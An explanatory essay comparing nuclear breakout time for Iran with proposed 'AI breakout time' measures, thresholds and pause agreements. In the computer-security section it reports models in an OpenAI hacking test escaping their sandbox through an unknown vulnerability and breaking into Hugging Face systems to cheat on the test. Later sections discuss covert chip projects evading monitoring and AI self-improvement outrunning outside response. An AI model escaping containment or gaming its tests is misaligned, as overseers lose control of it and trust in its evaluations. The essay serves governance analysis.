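# Measuring the distance to dangerous AI: capability gaps, breakout time, and the work of access, integration and deployment

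## What does it mean to measure the distance to a dangerous capability?

A capability-gap metric measures how far an AI model, a company or a country is from some level of ability. In AI safety and governance, that level is usually one at which the technology could contribute to serious harm, for instance by guiding an amateur through making a biological weapon. Some of these metrics are test scores, while others are expressed in months, money or computing power. The best known, breakout time, comes from nuclear arms control, where it means roughly how long a state would need to produce the material for a bomb, working at full speed.

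Developers use such measures to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, and people who design international agreements use them to judge whether inspectors could detect a violation in time. The difficulty for both groups is that a model that performs a dangerous task in a test can still need a great deal of work before it can do so in the world, or someone may have already done that work.

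### Frontier models and how people reach them

A frontier model is one of the few most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Training one produces a very large set of numbers, called weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

Legislators needed a sharper definition and based it on the amount of computation used in training. In *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado reports that California, New York and Illinois set the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations, while the European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk from 10^25. She finds no strong technical basis for these figures. A developer can derive a small, cheap model from a large one and keep much of its behaviour, and newer "reasoning" models do much of their computing when they answer a question rather than during training. Two models with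 the same abilities can therefore fall on different sides of a threshold.

Most people use a frontier model through a hosted service. They type into a web page, or their software sends a request to the developer's servers, and they get back only the output. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) calls this a "closed model" because the user cannot see what happens between input and output. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights and the code to run them, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that a developer cannot recall an open-weight model after release, and that users can remove its safeguards more easily and run it where nobody monitors them.

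### Dangerous capabilities, tests and thresholds

A dangerous capability is something an AI system can do that would remove or weaken an obstacle to a specified serious harm. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from a Washington think tank, gives nearly the same definition and adds that an impressive skill does not qualify automatically. It depends on who is using it. A model that explains uranium enrichment does little for a person without centrifuges or fissile material. A state with a civilian nuclear industry might get real use out of the same explanation. (CSIS pictures what an actor already has as the built part of a ladder leading up to a gate.)

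In a dangerous-capability test, testers give a model tasks related to a particular harm and score the results. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) reviewed the tests that companies had described and found that some were relatively easy, such as answering questions about chemical and biological weapons. A model that fails an easy test is probably far from dangerous, but one that passes may or may not be close. He proposed "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could run in practice. In one, the model would guide an amateur through the whole of a safe task as difficult as producing a chemical or biological weapon. He granted that even a model that passed might not raise real-world risk. But no harder practical test would remain, so he thought people should then act as if the capability were probably there.

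Other tests compare people who have the model with people who have only existing tools. The model's uplift is how much more likely the first group is to succeed.

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer, regulator or treaty requires a response. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the policies of twelve AI companies and found capability thresholds in nine. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, for example, covers a model that gives novices meaningful help towards creating known threats, beyond the help they could get from tools available in 2021. Once a model reaches that level, OpenAI's policy requires safeguards before release.

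*Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes this as an "if-then" structure. It treats crossing the threshold as a reason for closer assessment and perhaps stronger protection, though the model may cause no harm in the setting its developer has planned.

### Two distances that are easy to confuse

Some metrics measure how far a model is from a threshold for dangerous capability. Others measure how far one developer or type of model is behind another, such as a Chinese laboratory behind an American one, or open-weight models behind closed ones. People often treat news about one distance as news about the other, although each can change independently. If two companies advance at the same pace, the gap between them stays constant while both approach the threshold. If the leader stops and the follower catches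 up, the gap closes, but the leader is no nearer to the threshold.

Four units are in common use:

- **Test score.** The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in a set of real software. Against an imaginary threshold of 90%, that agent would be 13 points short.
- **Time.** *AI Breakout Time*, an essay of September 2026, proposes a pause on development that would keep permitted models at least two to three years of work away from dangerous ones.
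- **Resources.** A developer whose largest training run used 10^25 operations would need ten times as much computation to reach the line in California's law.
- **Months of lag.** In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported on cyber tasks that leading open-weight systems performed about as well as closed systems released four to seven months earlier. An earlier set of its tests had put the lag at six to ten months.

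The lag figures come from *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a study of whether withholding a model's weights gains time. They cover only cyber tasks, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also puts the general lag of open-weight models at "several months".

These units can't be converted into one another at a fixed rate. Even two distances measured in months can differ a good deal, as Gan (2026) shows in *Agreements Have a Clock* with a model of a leading country and a follower. The follower is six months behind, meaning that the leader had the follower's present ability six months ago. Yet if the leader halts, the follower still needs twelve months to catch up, because most of its early progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader, and it gains less this way as the gap closes. Gan took both figures from a published scenario and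 calls the calibration illustrative, so the ratio of two is not a measurement. The distinction between lag and catch-up time doesn't depend on those figures, since lag is the time since the leader was at the follower's present level, while catch-up time is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* also distinguishes three things: the lag between release dates, the time a given actor needs to switch to a substitute model, and an attack that someone has actually carried out. We can't infer from the lag alone how long the switch takes or whether anyone has carried out an attack.

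### The chain from model to harm

Turning a capability into an effect takes three kinds of work: access, integration and deployment. These are easier to see in a harmless case, such as medical diagnosis. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI systems have diagnosed patients more accurately than physicians in some simulated settings, though they lack the reliability and consistency that real clinical use requires. Suppose a hospital learns of such a result and wants to use such a model to change how its doctors treat patients. The **capability** exists, at least on simulated cases.

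**Access work** is what an actor must do before it can use a capable model: gain an account or approval, get past safeguards, obtain the weights, or pay for computing power. Our hospital can sign a contract with a hosted service, but it must then send patient data to someone else's servers and persuade its lawyers that this is allowed. It can also download an open-weight model and run it on its own machines. The model itself may be the cheapest part. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested nine models on cancer-treatment decisions and reports that running one open-weight model through the test cost $2.07 in total.

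**Integration work** connects the model to the tools, data, permissions, people and equipment that the task needs. A diagnostic model is of little use without access to the patient's scans and blood results, so engineers have to link it to the hospital's records. Somebody must also decide whether it may only read those records or also order tests, and where its suggestions will appear on a doctor's screen. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that connects several models to a chat window, web access and other software.

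**Deployment work** is the work of running the connected system in the real world, at the needed scale and reliability, until it has an effect. Many writers use "deployment" more narrowly, for the moment when a developer makes a system available. The hospital has to train staff on every ward, watch for errors and decide who is responsible for them. This can be the longest part. In the oncology test, the rate of what the study counted as hard failures was about 4 to 8% in a group of more cautious open-weight models and as high as about 21% in the more aggressive closed ones. Such rates may be tolerable in a benchmark, but on a cancer ward someone has to catch each failure before it reaches a patient.

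The model has an **effect** only when it changes the treatment patients receive. If doctors look at its suggestions but treat patients as they did before, it has had no effect, however well it scored.

The same chain applies to harm. A criminal group with a capable model must also gain access, connect the model to something and use it against a target. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, states that its scores describe potential harm. Actual harm also depends on the environment in which the model runs, the user's intent and any filter on the output.

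An actor doesn't have to start on these links in order. A second hospital, for example, might have installed an earlier diagnostic model two years ago. Its records are already connected, its staff know the routine, and its lawyers have given their approval. When a better model appears, this hospital may only need to replace one component and check the results, while the first hospital has to begin a long project.

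### How a metric that stops at capability can mislead

Dangerous-capability test scores and lags between release dates cover only the first link. Anyone using such a metric needs to know when leaving out the later links is misleading, and in which direction.

Suppose a model is twelve months short of a threshold, and an actor needs twenty-four months for access, integration and deployment. Harm is thirty-six months away if the actor waits for the model before starting that work, twenty-four if the actor can start now, and twelve if the work is already done. The measured distance to the threshold is twelve months in all three cases. Treating the threshold as the moment of harm would therefore cause too much alarm in the first case, while counting on a delay after the threshold would be a serious mistake in the third.

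Evidence from biology suggests that the links after capability can be long. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a trial with 153 participants found that AI had no significant effect on completing a multi-stage laboratory procedure. A metric built on the written task would have placed novices much closer to a weapon than one built on the laboratory task. The trial used models from mid-2025, and its result does not rule out a modest effect or carry over to experts. In August 2026, researchers synthesised and tested nearly 300 bacteria-infecting viruses that they had designed with specially trained models, and 16 worked. They already had the laboratory, the DNA synthesis and the skill, so the links after capability were short for them.

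In computer security, the access, integration and deployment that a dangerous capability requires are often in place before the model arrives. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing an internal test of hacking skill had escaped their isolated environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. The models were already running on their developer's computers, so they needed no account. A hacking test has to provide tools and a machine to use them on, and the target was online. The models lacked a route to the internet, and by OpenAI's preliminary account they made one by exploiting an unknown vulnerability. Allowing extra time for access, integration and deployment would have been almost no use in this case. One break-in does not show that every target is as exposed, and CSIS itself thinks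 that cyber capabilities are reaching the world faster than most others.

The error can go further, because integration sometimes changes what a model can do. Performance depends on the tools, time and instructions a model receives, so a model that falls below a threshold when tested alone may pass it once connected to the right software. Harm could then come before the metric reaches zero.

Some thresholds already include part of the later work. OpenAI's "Critical" level for biology, as METR quotes it, covers a model that, once connected to tools and equipment, could complete the full synthesis of a biological threat without human intervention. In one of Meta's threat scenarios, small groups of low or moderate skill can consistently carry out complex laboratory procedures. Testers cannot assess either of these with a list of questions, because they would need equipment for the first and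 people at a laboratory bench for the second.

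## How is nuclear breakout time calculated, and what does it leave out?

Nuclear breakout time usually measures only how long a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Countries can also build bombs from plutonium, but most people know the term from discussions of Iran, which is more likely to use uranium. Breakout time became the headline figure of the 2015 nuclear deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme. The usual estimate of Iran's breakout time before the deal was about two to three months, and the Obama administration wanted at least a year.

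Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is U-235, the isotope a uranium bomb needs. To raise that share, Iran feeds uranium hexafluoride gas into centrifuges, which spin it fast enough to separate the lighter U-235 from the U-238. Fuel for power reactors typically contains less than 5% U-235 and weapons uranium about 90%, according to the US Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026).

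### How much uranium is enough

Breakout calculations usually end at a "significant quantity" of nuclear material. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, defines this as roughly the amount for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive can't be ruled out. For highly enriched uranium, meaning 20% U-235 or more, that is 25 kg of U-235. At weapons grade, this takes about 27 kg of uranium, because some of the metal is still U-238.

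The IAEA uses this figure to plan inspections. People often treat it as the least a bomb requires, or as one bomb's worth, but *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) argues that both readings are wrong. Inspections must be frequent enough that nobody can divert a significant quantity between visits. If the agency cut its figure for plutonium from 8 kg to the 4 kg that the US Department of Energy uses, inspectors would have to come about twice as often, and the agency is already short of money.

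A real bomb might need less. *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* (Lincy and Milhollin, 2025) allows 20 kg of weapons-grade uranium per weapon, 16 kg of which ends up in the core. It also cites experts who think a moderately skilled designer could manage with 7 kg by accepting a somewhat smaller explosion than Hiroshima's. But a country building its first bomb would probably want a margin for error, as Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* points out.

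### Working out the time

Analysts measure enrichment effort in separative work units, or SWU, which reflect both the amount of uranium processed and how far its U-235 content has to rise. The basic sum is then short:

breakout time = SWU needed ÷ (number of centrifuges × SWU each produces per year)

Olli Heinonen, a former deputy director-general of the IAEA, gave the figures for early 2015 in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*. Producing one significant quantity from natural uranium takes about 5,000 SWU. Iran had about 9,000 working IR-1 centrifuges, its first-generation model, and each produced between 0.75 and 1 SWU a year. At the higher rate, they would produce 9,000 SWU a year and reach 5,000 in 0.56 of a year, or between six and seven months. At the lower rate, it would take almost nine months.

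But Iran already had a stock of partly enriched uranium, and most of the work of enrichment comes at the beginning. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are U-235. If no U-235 is lost, enriching the uranium to 3.67% means removing about 810 of the other atoms. Getting from there to 19.75% means removing about 155 more, and getting from 19.75% to 90% means removing only about 28.

Simon Henderson, writing for the Washington Institute, takes the work needed per kilogram from a spreadsheet by the physicist Richard Garwin. The last two columns below apply those figures to 27.8 kg of 90% enriched uranium, which contains 25 kg of U-235, and to Iran's enrichment capacity of 9,000 SWU a year. They assume Iran has enough of each starting material.

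| Starting material | SWU per kg of 90% uranium | SWU for one significant quantity | Time at 9,000 SWU a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.711%) | 170.42 | about 4,730 | 6.3 months |
| Low-enriched (3.67%) | 63.29 | about 1,760 | 2.3 months |
| Enriched to 19.75% | 17.70 | about 490 | 20 days |

So a country can cut its breakout time by a factor of ten without adding a single centrifuge.

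These figures assume ideal conditions, but centrifuges break, and Iran would have to rearrange them to reach higher enrichment. Realistic estimates can be much longer. *Can Iran Make a Bomb (2009)* estimated that Iran would need about a year to make a significant quantity, but called three years more realistic. Press reports at the time suggested that Iran already had enough material.

### Where the one-year figure came from

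Before an interim agreement in 2013, Iran was running more than 10,000 IR-1 centrifuges and had about 200 kg of uranium gas enriched to 20%, nearly enough for a bomb after further enrichment. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020) gives these figures and puts Iran's breakout time at that point at two to three months.

The 2015 deal limited both inputs to the calculation, centrifuges and enriched uranium. It let Iran enrich with only 5,060 IR-1s for ten years and capped its stock at 300 kg of gas enriched to 3.67% for fifteen. One bomb takes roughly 1,000 kg of such material, so Iran would have had to start mostly from natural uranium. At 1 SWU per machine per year, 5,060 machines would need just under a year to do 5,000 SWU of work. The permitted stock would shorten that somewhat, while breakdowns and rearranging the machines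 would lengthen it.

Not everyone calculated a year under such limits. Heinonen estimated seven to eight months for a possible deal with 6,500 centrifuges and 500 kg of low-enriched gas. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington group that specialises in these calculations, estimated a full year for 6,000 centrifuges and the same 500 kg. The 500 extra centrifuges can't explain the gap. Experts who start from the same numbers also disagree about how well the centrifuges perform and how long it takes to set them up, which is why Crisis Group's *Missing the point on Iran’s nuclear breakout time* (2015) calls breakout time an estimate, not a measurement.

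Alan Kuperman, a professor at the University of Texas, had a more basic objection. The deal would leave Iran with about 14,000 spare centrifuges in storage, and he thought it "laughable" to assume that a country racing for a bomb would keep them there. Brookings agreed that Iran would take them out, but replied that Iran had never installed more than about 6,000 in a year, that hastily assembled centrifuges tend to break, and that inspectors would be very unlikely to miss thousands being installed.

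The year was meant to give other countries time to respond. If Iran did not try to hide what it was doing, Heinonen expected inspectors to notice within two weeks and the IAEA's board to take another week or two. If Iran did hide it, the agency would depend on environmental samples, which take at least two months to analyse, and a second round would take about another month. He estimated this would leave three or four months to act. Iran could also "creep out" by letting its stock grow slowly past the limit, perhaps while blaming delays at a conversion plant.

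### From material to weapon

The calculation covers only the time needed to produce enough gas. Iran would still have to turn the gas into metal, cast and machine a core, surround it with explosives that go off at the same instant, and make the weapon small enough for a missile.

How long it takes to turn the material into a weapon depends mostly on what Iran has already done. The IAEA allows one to three weeks for turning highly enriched uranium compounds into finished metal parts. That estimate assumes that every facility exists and that the country has practised with dummy components and built and tested all the non-nuclear parts. It excludes final assembly. Crisis Group, which made no such assumptions, allowed 6 to 18 months to get from the material to a weapon mounted on a missile.

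American officials estimated in 2015 that the weapon work would take about a year. Iran could do it at the same time as the enrichment, so the whole project would also take about a year, as the Congressional Research Service explains. By the spring of 2022 the State Department thought that Iran could make the material in as little as one week, but it still allowed about a year for the weapon work. **Breakout time had fallen from a year to a week, and the estimated time to a weapon had hardly moved.**

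Later estimates of the time to a weapon are shorter. In May 2026, Slattery, Landay and Banco reported for Reuters, citing unnamed sources, what US intelligence had concluded before and after the June 2025 bombing of Iran's nuclear sites.

| Estimate | Material for one bomb | A weapon | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2015, with the deal in force | at least 1 year | about 1 year | Congressional Research Service |
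| Israel, June 2020 (leaked) | 6 months | about 2 years | Arms Control Association |
| United States, spring 2022 | as little as 1 week | about 1 year | Congressional Research Service |
| United States, before the June 2025 strikes | probably under 1 week | 3–6 months | Congressional Research Service (material); Slattery and colleagues (weapon) |
| United States, after those strikes | none reported | 9–12 months | Slattery and colleagues |

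The estimates in the weapon column are not directly comparable. The American estimates of 2015 and 2022 are for a device that Iran could set off in a test, which is less advanced than a warhead on a missile. Mark Milley, then the top US military officer, told Congress in March 2023 that Iran needed "several months" for an actual weapon, but he did not explain his assumptions.

### One bomb is an odd goal

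Breakout time also assumes that Iran would want a single bomb. A country with one untested device has given its enemies a reason to attack and has little to deter them with, and testing the device would leave it with none. Thielmann (2014) therefore proposed also considering "effective breakout", the time needed to build a credible nuclear arsenal.

FPRI, an American foreign-policy think tank, made a similar distinction while criticizing the deal. It contrasted "nominal" breakout time, the figure calculated above, with the time needed to enrich enough uranium to be reasonably sure of ending up with a usable weapon. Two bombs' worth would be enough if the first test succeeded. But North Korea's first two tests failed, and FPRI thought even three bombs' worth would be a gamble for Iran.

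How much longer it takes to enrich uranium for a small arsenal than for one bomb depends on the starting stock. Lincy and Milhollin calculate that 3,000 of Iran's second-generation IR-2m centrifuges, starting from natural uranium, would take four months to enrich enough for one weapon and 20 months for five. But with all its working centrifuges and the 60% enriched uranium it had by May 2025, Iran could have enriched enough for five in about a week.

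FPRI also doubted that a longer breakout time was worth what negotiators were giving up for it. If the United States or Israel decided to bomb, they would need only a few weeks. Iran would probably make its attempt at Fordow, an enrichment plant deep under a mountain, and would not need to hurry once the centrifuges were running there. The time to stop it would be while Iran was still moving equipment in. Crisis Group was much more supportive of a deal, but it also saw little practical difference between breakout times of 6, 12 and 24 months, because air strikes could begin within days.

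### Secret plants

The one-year estimate covered only the facilities that Iran had declared to inspectors. American intelligence thought Iran was more likely to make bomb material in secret facilities, though neither the US government nor the IAEA has publicly described evidence that it is doing so. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who Cares about an Iranian Nuclear Breakout?* (2014) called making the material in secret a "sneak-out" and identified it as the danger to watch for.

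Crisis Group lists North Korea, Iraq, Syria, Libya and Romania among the countries that pursued nuclear weapons in secret, with mixed success, and Iran built both of its main enrichment plants covertly. According to Lincy and Milhollin, no country has ever rushed to build a bomb by diverting material from inspected sites.

Better centrifuges make an undeclared enrichment plant easier to hide. The 3,000 IR-2m centrifuges that could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in four months would fit into a space about twice the size of an ice-hockey rink. If Iran could also bring in uranium it had already enriched to 20% or 60%, it would need only days or weeks. A breakout time calculated for the declared plants leaves out these possibilities.

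### Iran at zero

In June 2022 the Institute for Science and International Security said that Iran's breakout time had fallen to zero. Iran then had 43.1 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which contains slightly more than 25 kg of U-235. Albright and Burkhard (2022), in *Iranian Breakout Timeline Now at Zero*, considered that enough for an explosive device without further enrichment. The State Department put breakout time at one week that spring because it counted the time needed to reach weapons grade.

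Iran did not go on to build a bomb, and a public US intelligence assessment in 2025 still said that it was not building one. This is consistent with Albright and Burkhard, who were writing about material and allowed several months for a crude weapon and a year or two for one on a missile. But it shows how little we can infer about a government's intentions from breakout time. Crisis Group had made the same point in 2015, when Iran had spent four years less than six months away from having enough material for a bomb without rushing to produce it.

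Breakout time also cannot fall below zero. Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% grew more than ninefold over the next three years, to 408.6 kg, but by this definition its breakout time stayed at zero.

In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, destroying or badly damaging the three enrichment plants known to be operating. US intelligence then raised its estimate of how long Iran would need to build a weapon to between nine months and a year. The two countries attacked again from 28 February 2026, aiming mainly at conventional military targets, and Slattery and colleagues found two months later that the estimate had not changed. As far as anyone outside Iran knows, the country still has its enriched uranium, including about 440 kg enriched to 60%, which the IAEA considers enough for ten bombs if enriched further.

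Inspectors used to visit Iranian facilities almost daily. In November 2026 the IAEA reported that it had lost track of Iran's uranium stock more than a year earlier, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The IAEA also doesn't know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared to it in 2025, as The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reports. American and Iranian officials both said in 2026 that Iran had not resumed enrichment. The strikes probably moved Iran further from a bomb, but they also left outsiders without the figures they would need to calculate how far.

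Even before the strikes, the State Department expected that a return to the 2015 limits would give a breakout time shorter than the original twelve months, because Iran had since learned to run better centrifuges. *Coming Up Short*, a 2026 post, concludes that even a deal removing all of Iran's stocks and installed centrifuges would add less time than the 2015 agreement did.

### When it makes sense to stop at the material

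Negotiators relied on breakout time despite these omissions partly because they needed something to bargain over. A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service that breakout time helped to put numbers on American goals and to structure the talks about enrichment. An agreement can specify 5,060 centrifuges and 300 kg of gas, and inspectors can check those amounts much more easily than they can measure progress on a detonator.

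There is also a better reason to focus on the material. Making it is arguably the hardest and most expensive step towards a bomb, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations*, and the later steps are easier to hide. Lincy and Milhollin add that Iran could make the other components on a laboratory scale while it was still enriching uranium. The Institute for Science and International Security has warned that outsiders might see nothing of this work until Iran tested a device. They therefore have good cause to act when they see the material being made, since it may be the last step they can detect before a test.

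That can be overstated, since a US intelligence spokesperson said in 2024 that the United States could detect an Iranian effort to build a weapon. But the argument suggests that stopping the count early is sound when outsiders can observe the measured step and that step is the bottleneck, so the remaining work adds little time. The same test applies to measures of AI capability.

Iran has passed this test at some times and failed it at others. In 2003 the material was clearly the bottleneck. Albright and Burkhard think Iran was at least a few years short of having enough. By 2013 it could make a bomb's worth faster than it could build the device to hold it, as the Critical Threats Project (2013) noted. The 2015 deal slowed enrichment until making the material would take about as long as building the weapon, and it let inspectors monitor the work, so a one-year breakout time was a reasonable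 measure for the declared plants. By 2022 Iran needed a week to make the material and perhaps a year to build the weapon, so breakout time greatly exaggerated how close it was to a bomb. Since the 2025 strikes, enrichment may well be the bottleneck again, but inspectors are no longer there to observe it.

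## What is AI breakout time, and how would it set a limit on development?

AI breakout time is how long a capable team, working at full speed, would need to get from the models an agreement permits to a dangerous one. Negotiators planning a pause on AI development would decide how much breakout time they want and work back from that to how much development they can allow, as negotiators did with Iran's centrifuges.

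The September 2026 essay that proposes a margin of two to three years takes the Iran deal as its model. Its author would set the limit far enough below the dangerous level that others would have time to catch even a skilled, well-funded team before it got there. The author prefers this to more obvious ways to define a pause, such as freezing every company where it is, banning models above a dangerous-capability threshold, or capping the number of chips a company may hold. Models already help researchers build their successors, so the author expects the last fifth of the way to danger to take less time than the fifth before it. A model 80% of the way there might be harmless in itself and still let a developer who broke the rules reach the dangerous level before anyone noticed.

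### A pause with a margin

In this proposal, breakout time ends when AI reaches either of two capabilities. One is fully autonomous self-improvement, when AI systems can develop better AI systems without human help. The other is the ability to carry out biological attacks on people, for example by helping someone create and release a new deadly virus. Whichever capability is nearer has to set the limit on development.

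Two to three years is deliberately longer than the author thinks necessary. The aim is for the true figure to be at least one year, because institutions react slowly and many hold top-level meetings only once a year. The author admits this is somewhat arbitrary, but would rather aim for three years and get one than aim for one and get four months.

This would be hard to achieve, because the author estimates that full self-improvement is only one to two years away at the current pace, so today's best models are already too close. The author's instinct is to destroy the weights of at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. But development could still restart from the best open-weight models, which the author estimates are six to eight months behind. Adding that lag to the original estimate gives 18 to 32 months, so even this drastic step might fall short of two years.

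To get the rest, a pause would have to slow everyone down, which means limiting chips. The essay describes a trade-off between which model a pause permits and how many chips it permits. In its hypothetical example, a pause that allows GPT-6 and some number of chips per organisation might have about the same breakout time as one that allows an older model, Fable 5.0, and twice as many chips. Nobody has measured how many extra chips would actually offset using an older model.

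The body overseeing the pause would also need to be able to lower the limit. Suppose the best permitted model, Model 8, is 20% more powerful than Model 7, and someone leaks a method that makes AI algorithms 20% more efficient. The body should then consider ordering the destruction of Model 8 and a return to Model 7. If someone instead releases an open-weight model above the limit, nobody can take it back, so the body should cut the permitted number of chips. This makes sense if the purpose is to preserve the margin, but it's a remarkable power to give a treaty body, since a company that had obeyed every rule could lose its best model because someone else leaked a method.

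### Other uses of the clock

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, use the term more broadly to mean the time an actor would need to carry out any particular prohibited AI activity. They ask how long China or North Korea would take to produce a chip like Nvidia's H100, and how long a state would need to build a secret data centre, but they don't give figures.

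Breakout time matters especially if countries use threats of sabotage to deter one another from building dangerous AI. Deterrence can work only if they can detect and respond to a secret project faster than any country can break out. To lengthen breakout times, Barnett and Scher suggest dismantling data centres and chip plants, much as naval powers destroyed ships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. But if AI systems can already automate AI research, breakout could be very quick even with few chips. Countries might then have to delete those systems and go back to weaker ones, and it would be difficult to prove that they had done so.

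The most detailed estimate comes from *AI 2040: Plan A*, a July 2026 scenario describing what the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, thinks governments should do. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the plan would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. Without the plan, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 in the scenario. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to monitor each other's chips, so the group had to work out how far either country could get with hidden chips.

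A reader's comment under *Additional research for Plan A* quotes an estimate that, if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could probably obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median was 1.5 million H100-equivalents (the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power), before allowing for the chance that someone detects the project later.

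One branch of the scenario follows a covert Chinese project with about 500,000 AI chips, compared with about 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. One reader calculated that the project would not reach superintelligence until about 2044, even though the pause began in 2030, perhaps a year before the leading developers would have reached it. The reader asked why one year of work would take the project more than ten years, especially when the deal makes nearly all new algorithms public. A co-author replied that computing power is a key driver of progress and that the covert project would have very little. About half of the 200 million chips would otherwise be used for AI research, which is 200 times what the project has.

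The reply explains why the project would be slow, but not why it would take ten or fifteen years. If progress were proportional to computing power, a year's work for 100 million chips would take 500,000 chips 200 years. The scenario therefore works only if extra chips bring sharply diminishing returns, or if the covert project gets a lot of help from other people's algorithms. Small changes in either assumption could change the estimate by years. The group says that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain.

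The long estimate also applies only to secret cheating. Plan A lets the world's stock of chips keep growing but restricts the research that companies can do with them. Tom Davidson, a critic of the plan, calls those chips "dry tinder" because their owners could quickly redirect them if the deal collapsed. Kuperman made much the same objection to leaving Iran with thousands of spare centrifuges in storage. Gan finds a related problem even while a deal holds, because growing stocks of chips can shorten the time available to respond to a secret advance while the visible gap between two countries stays the same.

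*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) uses construction times to decide how much notice a country should give before leaving an agreement. If a country outside the agreement had just acquired enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and was starting to build a data centre for them, the members would want to be free of the limit by the time the data centre was finished. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, though the fastest planned for a gigawatt-scale site is twelve months. Finke therefore recommends four months' notice, which is shorter than the notice period in most of the 86 international agreements he uses for comparison.

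Finke's construction time ends when the building is ready, before any training begins. Finke also assumes that members can't reliably predict or prevent the build-up. For Finke, a short construction time is a reason to let members leave quickly, while in the September essay a short breakout time is a reason to tighten the limits.

### Inputs that are harder to count than centrifuges

The essay contrasts AI with uranium, saying that having half the material for a bomb does not speed up production of the other half. That isn't quite right, since enrichment gets easier as it goes on, but physicists can calculate by how much. Richer gas also doesn't improve the centrifuge, whereas a better model can help improve the process that produces the next one. AI researchers have no equivalent of the separative work unit for measuring how much work is left.

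Chips are the easiest input to observe. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. According to the essay, it produces about 60 machines a year, at $200 million to $400 million each. Large data centres are also hard to hide. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Plan A estimates that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare.

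Existing chips are a harder problem, because companies sold millions of them before anyone was keeping a full record of where they went. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. That is more than the covert project has in Plan A. Inspectors might find many of the smuggled chips in ordinary data centres, but sales records alone would be a poor guide to where they are.

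*Is a pause enforceable* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that inspectors could probably find a cluster as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents if its owner makes no active effort to conceal it. Concealment could raise that figure, perhaps by a lot, given what Plan A estimates China could divert. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a pause seems enforceable as long as a prohibited training run needs more chips than the smallest cluster inspectors could find.

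Some proposed limits would not meet this condition. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. An H100 chip can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, so at full efficiency 10,000 of them could reach the limit in little more than a day, and 1,000 in under two weeks. A run of that size would not necessarily produce a dangerous model, since the limit is deliberately cautious. But inspectors couldn't enforce the limit just by looking for large data centres, and the draft agreement also relies on supply-chain records, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers.

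Weights are even harder to monitor because they are files, and copying a file, unlike moving uranium, leaves nothing missing from the original site. Inspectors can watch a company delete its weights without learning whether another copy exists.

Algorithms may be the hardest thing to control, since a valuable one can fit in a researcher's head. Scher and colleagues expect a training run of 10^24 operations to produce more capable models in future than it does now, because algorithms and data will improve. They would restrict the research behind these improvements and check compliance partly through interviews. Plan A would also slow algorithmic progress, but it would make AI research public and rely mainly on extra chips for further progress, on the grounds that algorithms, unlike chips, spread to covert projects.

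Neither approach is likely to stop progress completely. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's writing, warns that this kind of deal becomes impossible once people can train a dangerous model on hardware a university might own. Breakout time can therefore shrink even while every party obeys the rules.

### From a dangerous model to harm

For self-improvement, a breakout time that counts only the time needed to build the model leaves out fairly little. The developer already has the weights and the computers to run them on. If it has been using its models for research, its engineers have also done most of the work of connecting them to code, data and training clusters. A team that stole the weights would have more to do, but much of that would be finding chips, which the estimates are already meant to include.

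Some time would probably pass between self-improvement and harm. Scher and colleagues say that AI systems doing their own research might take months or a few years to produce substantially superhuman AI. But all of this could happen inside the developer's data centres, so it would be rash for outsiders to count on having that time to respond.

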